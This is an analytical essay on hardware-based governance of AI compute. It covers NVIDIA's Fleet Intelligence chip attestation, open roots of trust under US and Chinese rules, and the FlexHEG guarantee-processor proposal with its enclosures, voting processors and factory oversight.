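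Both statements can be true. A timing-based location check needs only a network connection and a key that stays in the chip, not a GPS receiver or other tracking hardware. Part of the Chinese regulator's claim now looks more plausible than it did in July 2025, because NVIDIA evidently could build a way to locate its chips, but this does not show that the H20 had a hidden one.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, consists of an agent on the customer's server and a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent sends the service each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with data about the server and its network. NVIDIA says the agent can also request measurements of the chip's firmware. The chip signs these measurements with a key that depends on NVIDIA's root of trust, and another NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail.

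NVIDIA has gradually made this less optional. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips.

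Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or consequence for refusing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, called the new export measures "another hurdle" but said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Customers like his still know about the software and agree to it, but they hardly control it.

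Timing also gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light travels 32 kilometres and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a brief delay in the network or in computing a signature enlarges the area where the chip might be. The method can usually distinguish between countries but not between neighbouring data centres, and cannot identify who is renting the chip from abroad.

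### Open software on a closed root of trust

NVIDIA has kept its promise about the agent, which anyone may read and change under the Apache 2.0 licence. The parts that the agent relies on are less open:

| Part | What it does | Can outsiders read the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Collects data and sends it | Yes |
| Attestation software kit | Requests signed measurements from the chip | Yes |
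| GPU management package | Supplies chip data to the agent | Not all of it |
| Cloud services | Judge the measurements, produce reports | No |
| Root of trust in the chip | Holds the key and signs | No |

NVIDIA counts the management package among its open-source tools, but its installation instructions for the agent specify a version of the package with "proprietary" in its name.

Publishing the agent mainly reassures the chip's owner. A cloud company can read the code, confirm that it only collects data about the machines, and check what it sends. In warhead inspection terms, this helps the host check for leaks but does little for the inspector. The owner can also change the agent to report whatever temperature or workload they like. Only measurements signed by the chip are protected against such changes, and the signing code is closed.

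NVIDIA's audit reports have a similar limit. The company can sign a list of a customer's chips, and anyone can check the signature with free software. According to NVIDIA's *Reports*, a successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The chips could still have sent false data. NVIDIA also does not enter the signatures in a public log, where outsiders could notice if it issued two different reports on the same chips.

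Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20, the chip that started the dispute, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the software could not provide even this limited assurance about it.

An open root of trust would let outsiders read the boot ROM, the code that signs measurements and the RTL of the circuit that protects the key. Chinese engineers could look for a command that shuts the chip down, and American engineers could look for ways to fake its location. They would still have to examine the manufactured chips and the circuits around the root of trust. NVIDIA is helping to develop Caliptra, an open root of trust, but has not publicly identified a GPU that contains it.

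### Published designs under US export rules

An American company could probably share such a block with China lawfully if it made the block public. Under section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations, technology or software counts as "published" when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. Published technology is generally outside the regulations. Even Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what they may receive under the regulations, can therefore download OpenTitan's RTL.

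Encryption software has a special rule because the United States once treated it as a weapon. Published encryption source code falls outside US export regulations, but the publisher must first notify the government if the code uses non-standard cryptography. OpenTitan and Caliptra mostly use algorithms approved by the US standards agency NIST, so the notification requirement is a small burden for them.

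The exemption covers what the developers have published, not everything they know. Making the same block in two countries would involve several other kinds of exchange:

| What an American party shares | Usual position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Public RTL, firmware and tests | Outside the regulations |
| An unpublished netlist, layout or set of changes | Controlled; the need for a licence depends on the technology and the recipient |
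| Help for a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips | Needs a licence, even if the design is public |
| An accelerator that contains the block | Subject to the limits on AI chips |
| Private details of an unfixed flaw | May be controlled until someone publishes them |

A US rule from October 2022 restricts how American citizens, residents and companies may support production at plants that make advanced chips, whether or not the items involved are American. An engineer could post an improvement to Caliptra on a public website, but might need a licence to help a Chinese foundry fit the same code into an advanced accelerator. A separate governance chip made with an older process would raise fewer difficulties, because the rule is aimed at advanced chipmaking.

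Both American and Chinese rules can restrict the sharing of undisclosed flaws. OpenTitan gives some members early notice of flaws under a non-disclosure agreement, so that information is not published. American rules on hacking tools make an exception for reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, but this might not cover a rival government's inspectors. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

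A treaty under which both governments learned of flaws at the same time would probably need exceptions in both countries' laws. Without those exceptions, each government could hear first about the flaws its own researchers found.

### The argument over RISC-V

Congress has already debated whether China should benefit from RISC-V, the open instruction set used by the processor cores in OpenTitan and Caliptra. Companies anywhere may build RISC-V processors without paying for a licence to use the instruction set. Chinese companies including Alibaba, Huawei and ZTE joined the organisation that maintains it. The organisation moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried that politics might interrupt their access.

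In late 2023 lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American cooperation with Chinese companies on the RISC-V instruction set. They argued that China was using American expertise to escape its dependence on processor designs that the United States could control. One proposal would have required Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese entities. RISC-V International replied that RISC-V is an open standard like Ethernet or USB, and that splitting it would hurt companies everywhere. American firms also stood to lose influence over a standard that others would keep developing.

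The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and would have to avoid harming American companies in international groups. The Biden administration left office without imposing a special restriction on RISC-V.

This tested the exemption for published technology only to a limited extent, because an instruction set tells a designer which commands a processor must obey, and the designer still has to build the processor. OpenTitan and Caliptra supply the working circuit, so a critic could argue that they give a rival more help. But a root of trust adds no computing power, and China can already build secure boot without these designs. A new restriction could stop Americans from joining a shared project, but it couldn't recall source code that Chinese engineers had already copied.

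### China's cryptographic standards

China has its own set of standard algorithms, and they would prevent the two countries from simply adopting today's Caliptra unchanged. The Chinese standards differ from Caliptra's at nearly every step:

| Task | Caliptra | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional signature | ECDSA on a 384-bit curve | SM2, on a 256-bit curve |
| Hash | Mainly SHA-384 and SHA-512 | SM3 |
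| Encryption | AES | SM4 |

These differences would show up in every attestation. A chip that hashed its firmware with SM3 would report a different measurement from one that used SHA-384, even for identical firmware. It would also derive a different identity and sign with a key that an American verifier might not accept.

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, requires operators of critical infrastructure to use approved commercial cryptography where other laws and rules call for it. It does not ban foreign algorithms from every Chinese data centre, and Chinese companies use AES widely, but an agreement between states would probably involve government systems, where the national standards matter most. Similarly, American agencies normally have to buy cryptographic products tested against NIST's standards, which do not include China's SM2, SM3 or SM4.

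Each side has both security and industrial reasons for its preference. NIST approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose constants could have hidden a master key. It withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted such a key. The Chinese algorithms are public and appear in international standards, but American officials would want their own cryptographers to examine any circuit that relied on them.

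China has its own roots of trust. Its Trusted Cryptography Module is a counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module found in most PCs, built around Chinese cryptographic algorithms. A newer standard defines a Trusted Platform Control Module, which starts before the main processor, checks the first firmware and can stop the machine from booting. This is close to what Caliptra does in subsystem mode, so the two countries already agree on much of what a root of trust should do, but they disagree about whose cryptography and certificates it should use.

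One solution would be to include both sets of algorithms in a single design. Each chip would compute two hashes and sign every report twice, so each government could check the signature it trusted. Caliptra already does something similar when it adds a post-quantum signature to its conventional one. The circuits for SM3 and SM4 would be small compared with the rest of Caliptra, but reviewers would have more to check and two certification bodies would have to approve the result. A chip that used both sets would also be easier to inspect than one with a fuse that switched between them, because the inspector would not have to find out how the fuse was set.

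OpenTitan would be easier than Caliptra to adapt to Chinese cryptography. Its accelerator for public-key arithmetic is programmable, so developers could probably add SM2 in firmware. Caliptra's signature circuit supports only one fixed curve and would need new RTL. Both designs would also need changes to the boot ROM before manufacture. Post-quantum signatures would be harder to settle because Caliptra's hardware already implements NIST's choice, and a Chinese standards institute began inviting proposals for China's own algorithms in February 2025.

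### Chinese use of published designs

No Chinese company is publicly known to sell a chip containing OpenTitan or Caliptra. This is weak evidence that Chinese engineers don't use the code, because the licence lets them use it without telling anyone. Chinese groups do publish and reuse other chip designs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, a fast RISC-V processor whose RTL is public, and Alibaba's chip division has published several smaller cores. Although these are processors rather than roots of trust, they show that Chinese institutions are willing to let foreigners read their RTL.

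A Chinese accelerator maker could add SM2 to Caliptra on its own, but existing reviews would not cover the new parts. For both countries to use an identical block, either Caliptra's four American founders would have to accept the Chinese algorithms into an official release, or the two governments would have to set up a separate joint project.

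## FlexHEG: a proposal for governance processors that rival states could audit

The most detailed published proposal for what a joint project between two governments could build is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Petrie and colleagues set out in a three-part report in April 2025. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the report. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had developed the original concept, co-wrote it with three others.

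FlexHEG would seal each AI accelerator and a guarantee processor, its term for a governance block, in an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor would observe the accelerator's work and sign claims about it. Several parties, which could be governments, would have to approve any change to the rules.

The same hardware could support both verification and enforcement. For verification, the guarantee processor only reports, and the enclosure only has to show afterwards that someone opened it. For enforcement, the guarantee processor also blocks forbidden jobs, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the block. Enforcement is much harder because a government that has openly abandoned an agreement does not mind leaving evidence of tampering.

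### Where the guarantee processor sits

Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, because a plug-in device might receive false data. An owner who bypassed the interlock would cut the accelerator off from its data and instructions. The interlock could also treat most of the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's maker would have to disclose less of its design.

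The interlock would encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure, so that only approved accelerators could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work this would take for NVIDIA's H100, as a share of the chip's own computing power:

| Position of the interlock | Data passing through | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its memory | 3,000 GB per second | 11% |
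| On the fast links between accelerators | 900 GB per second | 3% |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 GB per second | 0.5% |

The FlexHEG proposal describes the network card as the most promising place for outsiders to start. The card handles the least data, and a data centre can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already puts its own network cards in servers with NVIDIA accelerators. But the 72 accelerators in an NVIDIA NVL72 rack exchange data over separate links, so an interlock on the network card could monitor only data entering or leaving the rack unless it also read the accelerators' memory.

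### From a count of operations to a signed certificate

Suppose a developer wants to prove that no more than 10^26 operations went into a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how a cluster of FlexHEG devices could keep count:

1. The developer switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock gives its accelerator a new session number and sets the count to zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations its accelerator performs. It could read the accelerator's performance counters, scan the code it runs or estimate the count from power use.
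3. When an accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every accelerator that contributed and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate based on the log.

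The total is the sum of the separate counts:

*T* = Σ *c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is the highest count in the log for accelerator *i*. Storing the counts separately keeps the system from counting the same work twice. For example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. If each device kept only a running total, B would return a total of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. A log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they normally exchange.

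A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, exporting the partly trained model and bringing it back as new data. The interlock would therefore record a hash of everything that enters the cluster. An auditor would have to confirm that they had either inspected the data with that hash or first seen the hash at least, say, three months earlier. Reaching 10^27 operations in ten separate runs would then take more than two years.

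The recipient checks the certificate like any other attestation. The certificate could contain the full log, which would make it possible to combine several models without double counting, or only a statement that the total was below the limit.

The weakest step is the local count, because a backdoor in the accelerator could falsify its performance counters. Petrie and Aarne suggest having the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. The count could also miss work that never leaves an accelerator. For example, a developer could make a thousand attempts at generating a piece of training data and send on only the best one.

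### The enclosure

One way to detect an intruder is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its keys. It could also destroy the accelerator by applying a voltage surge or permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off.

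Petrie and colleagues want this system to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This would partly answer the Chinese regulator's concern about remote shutdown, because a signal from abroad could not destroy the chip. However, a guarantee processor set up for enforcement could still block jobs from running.

AI accelerators make the enclosure harder to build because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to flow through the walls without leaving a gap for a probe. The best comparable products protect much cooler chips. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying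 Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

FlexHEG does not need perfect enclosures to limit large training runs, because a cheater would have to open thousands of them. Protecting a secret model is harder, because a thief may need to break into only one device that holds it.

### Who can change the rules

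The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Any *k* parties can therefore force a change, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. For example, if five governments require four signatures, any two of them can block an update, and if they require all five, any one can.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might stop working unless it receives an update about every three months. This would prevent owners from ignoring new rules, but it would also make blocking an update more serious than it is for ordinary software. A government that refused to sign an update could stop every accelerator covered by the agreement, including its rivals'.

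Petrie and Aarne's remedy is a minimal set of rules that nobody can revoke. If the governments fell out, the accelerators would keep running at reduced speed under those rules. But nobody could repair a security flaw in this fallback version without the owner's cooperation.

### Three ways to get a design that both sides trust

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival governments could settle on a design by adopting an existing one, developing a new one together, or having each bloc make its own version of the critical parts.

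For the first option, Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, an open-source operating system core. They prefer such projects to commercial security modules, which are often tied to one maker's other products and designed to resist less determined attackers. They worry most that someone could plant a subtle weakness during design that reviewers cannot recognise afterwards, as many suspect happened with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

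OpenTitan could provide much of the security that Petrie and Aarne ask for, but it is far too slow. They would like the guarantee processor to check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, and each unit performs trillions of operations per second. The core in Earl Grey, OpenTitan's chip design, executes at most 100 million instructions per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable open-source block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

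In a joint design, each side would have to justify every choice to the other, making it much harder to introduce a hidden weakness. But the process would be slow. Even OpenTitan's partners, who were not rival states, needed more than six years.

Aarne and Petrie expect logic and firmware to need a different approach from the enclosure. Reviewers can check logic and firmware that someone else has designed, and can sometimes prove them correct. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, cites HACMS, an American military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. No comparable proof exists for a metal enclosure full of sensors, so Aarne and Petrie think it may need a new joint design. The fastest sensible plan therefore seems to be to start from OpenTitan or Caliptra and focus the diplomatic effort on the enclosure.

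### Two processors or three

If the blocs could not agree on one design, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would sit in every enclosure, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

Suppose bloc A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit, and rigs its own processor to report half the true figure. Bloc B's processor reports the real total, so the outputs differ and the accelerator locks. B cannot easily use its processor to leak A's secrets either, because its output would then differ from that of A's processor.

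But B could lock every accelerator in A's data centres by building its processor to give a wrong answer from a certain date onwards. Disconnecting the data centres from the internet would not prevent this, because the processor needs only a clock. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that a single compromised processor could sabotage an accelerator in this way.

They also mention using three processors and letting them vote. If C makes the third and any two can overrule the other, B's processor can no longer lock the accelerator alone. The arithmetic is the same as for updates. If *k* of *n* processors must agree, it takes *k* rigged processors to approve a false report and *n* − *k* + 1 to stop the accelerator:

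| Processors in the enclosure | Who can approve a false report | Who can stop the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One, made by A | A | A |
| Two, made by A and B, which must agree | A and B together | Either one |
| Three, made by A, B and C, of which two must agree | Any two together | Any two together |

Voting works well only if C is independent of both A and B. Aarne and Petrie think separate processors are most practical when the world is divided into just two blocs, but that is also when a neutral third maker would be hardest to find. If C sided with B, they could stop A's accelerators and approve false reports about B's. A would then be worse off than with two processors, where B could stop A's accelerators but could not approve false reports alone.

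Processors could also disagree by accident. If each pair did so once in ten years, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 27 lockups a day, so the device would have to repeat the calculation before locking. It could also slow the accelerator down and call an inspector instead of stopping it, which would make sabotage less rewarding but leave a cheat with some computing power.

The blocs could avoid most of these problems if they wanted only verification. Each processor would sign its own report, each government would read the report from the processor it trusted, and neither processor would lock the chips. B's processor could still falsely report a violation by A, but this would lead to a dispute rather than shut down A's data centres.

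However many processors there are, both sides still have to trust the circuit that compares their outputs. Comparing two 256-bit values takes only about 500 gates, few enough for inspectors to examine every one, though the designers should avoid the XOR and XNOR cells that can look alike under an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie would protect this circuit with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They estimate that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's.

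### Watching the factory

A trusted design is useful only if the factory makes it faithfully. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight for guarantee processors, which an international body, the member states or both could carry out:

- **Locked production lines.** The machines would make only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorised a change.
- **Observers.** Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have someone on site.
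- **Independent testing.** Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chips from each line would go to testing sites at random.
- **Destructive inspection.** About one finished device in a thousand would undergo thorough tests, including attempts to trigger its self-disabling mechanism, and inspectors would photograph at least some of those chips in detail.
- **Random delivery.** Customers could not choose which devices they received, so a cheat could not arrange to buy a rigged batch.
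- **Outside researchers.** They could obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break them.

Sending batches to randomly chosen testing sites is a cheap and effective way to guard against cheating. If a cheater controls one of three sites, a rigged batch has a one in three chance of going there, but the chance that ten rigged batches all go there is about 1 in 59,000.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of this scheme would probably make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system. That seems right for crude changes, but a dormant Trojan that changed only the doping of a few transistors could get past all the layers, because it could pass the tests at every site and escape ordinary imaging. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects chip production well enough. They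 also recommend layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral organisations to carry them out.

Locking the production line is also much easier if the guarantee processor is a separate chip. If it were part of the accelerator, observers would have to oversee the manufacture of the whole accelerator, including the parts its maker keeps secret. But building it into the accelerator would stop a cheat from diverting accelerators before they had a guarantee processor, because the factory would make both at once.

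### How much to publish

Aarne and Petrie want the oversight procedures to be public, though they concede that secrecy might seem wiser for physical security. They argue that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would presumably know the procedures anyway, so publishing them would mostly let independent reviewers examine them.

The same argument supports publishing the guarantee processor's RTL and firmware if all the states develop or review the design together. It is weaker when the attackers are terrorists or thieves, who would not already know the design. It fails for another of Aarne and Petrie's ideas, in which two blocs build the enclosures for each other's accelerators. Each bloc would then be the most likely attacker of the enclosures around its own accelerators, and it would not already know their design.

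Petrie and Aarne were writing about enclosures in particular when they remarked that hardware makers rely on obscurity because physical security favours attackers. The makers of the four top-rated devices have published little about how their enclosures resist tampering. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024), a call for FlexHEG projects, made a similar distinction. It required grant recipients to publish their work as open source by default, but allowed exceptions for parts that reveal tampering, since publication might make them less effective.

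Publishing the design of a tamper-detecting enclosure could help an intruder. An anti-tamper radio sends signals around the inside of an enclosure and detects the changes that a drill or probe causes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure to learn how the sensor would react. Exact drawings would make that easier. The paper proposes adding a surface that can change how the signals travel. If the device changed the surface's setting unpredictably, an attacker with the drawings would still not know the current setting, which they would need to predict the sensor's reaction.

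An enclosure could also have a fingerprint, based on tiny random differences in its mesh, from which the device computes its secret key. Tampering would change the fingerprint and destroy the key. This method is too slow to stop a quick attack, so it would need active sensors as well. But the secret would then be a value unique to each device, instead of a design that many people must know.

A workable compromise might therefore look like this:

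| Part | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| RTL, firmware and rules of the guarantee processor | Everyone |
| Factory oversight procedures | Everyone |
| Detailed layout of the sensors and the disabling circuit | Inspectors from all participating states |
| Each enclosure's fingerprint and keys | Nobody |

The governments would have to share the enclosure's design with one another, because an undisclosed part might contain a transmitter or remote trigger. If they kept it from the public, they could still give selected researchers sealed samples to attack.

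### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They expected companies to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and thought AI developers might still be using the hardware in them years later.

By the report's own estimates, built-in hardware could not meet this target. Adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation was no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, the transition would have ended around the end of 2028 at the earliest. With a start in December 2026, it would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

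The 2027 target therefore depended on adding FlexHEG to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne thought an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could do this in two to four years if integration went smoothly. The project would develop an enclosure that reveals tampering, an open-source guarantee processor on a network card, and software to record and check the accelerators' work. The tasks they list would take at least 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts.

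As of early December 2026, nobody had announced a complete FlexHEG device, so large-scale use by the end of 2027 looks very unlikely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists FlexHEG among the mechanisms that require research and development, along with on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches. It also recommends FlexHEG as one of four investment priorities.

### Prototypes and money

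Publicly announced funding has been small compared with the $10 million to $100 million roadmap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American philanthropic programme, planned to give out $1 million to $4 million in its 2024 round and wanted convincing prototypes within 12 months. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database of grants, lists a $500,000 grant that year to the company Saturn Data for work on prototypes.

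By April 2025, a prototype could take detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. This is a useful start because power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, but the prototype is still far from an interlock that can read and block data. TamperSec, a start-up, is working on the other half of the problem, tamper protection. A recruitment post by jonathan h describes its product as an enclosure for AI hardware that would stop attackers from stealing models or disabling controls on the chip.

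In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded, open research programme. They stress commercial benefits, such as protecting companies' intellectual property when they export AI chips. Appealing to these benefits may be the best way to fund the early work, since few customers would buy an expensive enclosure to prepare for a treaty that does not exist.

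Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests a more gradual approach. Data centres could combine the attestation their chips already support with cameras that reveal tampering and records of who entered the building, then let outsiders check the evidence. This could begin with proprietary roots of trust, though a rival government would have little reason to believe their reports.

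### Rival proposals

Other researchers want to control accelerators with less hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing many small security blocks throughout an AI chip. Each block would check a signed licence, and a fresh random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old one. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, so the chip could resist tampering without a perfect enclosure.

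Checking a licence requires only a public key, so these blocks would have no signing key to steal. They also could not report what the chip had computed. Rival states would still need to see the design to make sure nobody had a second key, and Petrie and Aarne warn that circuits spread throughout an accelerator are hard for outsiders to audit.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) pose a more fundamental challenge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They think shared trust in a chip is so hard to establish that a verification system should not depend on it. Their device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and send the inspecting government a hash of everything that passes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random. The data centre's operator would then have to submit the matching data to a secure facility,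 which would check whether the declared work could have produced it.

Each side would supply some of the equipment and watch the other's, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator could use this copy to confirm that only correct hashes had left the building. When the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a value before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

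The design has serious gaps. It catches people who smuggle results out of a data centre, but it does not directly detect secret work inside it. Operators could also hide data in tiny variations in an AI model's answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input would prevent most of this leakage.

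The inspectors would also have to make sure that no other connection left the building. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines defences that existing data centres could add for this purpose. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device, but expect a demonstration version to take a small team a few months.

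The proposals differ in how much they rely on an open root of trust:

| Proposal | Does it need an open root of trust? |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Yes, if rival states are to believe its reports |
| Embedded off-switches | It needs an auditable licence check, but no signing key in the chip |
| Aarne's linked data-centre evidence | Not at first, but rival states would probably insist on one |
| Cankaya and colleagues' network device | No, although the facility that rechecks the work might use one |
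| Inspectors, cameras and power meters | No |

The network device looks like the better choice for an agreement that must start soon, because data centres could add it without changing their accelerators. FlexHEG could do more in the long run, because it could count operations inside the accelerator and stop a forbidden job, whereas the network device only gathers evidence. The two could also work together, since falsifying a FlexHEG report would be riskier if independent equipment might expose it.

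*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include verification on the chip, and all four also include verification by equipment outside it. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Governments can therefore treat an open root of trust as one safeguard among several, which is easier to achieve than making the whole agreement depend on it.

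Koopmanschap and Barten think the greatest difficulty is finding undeclared accelerators. The 2024 funding call suggested that FlexHEG would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary. A year later Aarne and Petrie concluded that early versions would very probably need both, since some enclosures would fail and many older accelerators would have no guarantee processor.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site below that size becomes more dangerous as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and guarantee processors would not detect it even if they worked perfectly and every declared accelerator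 had one.
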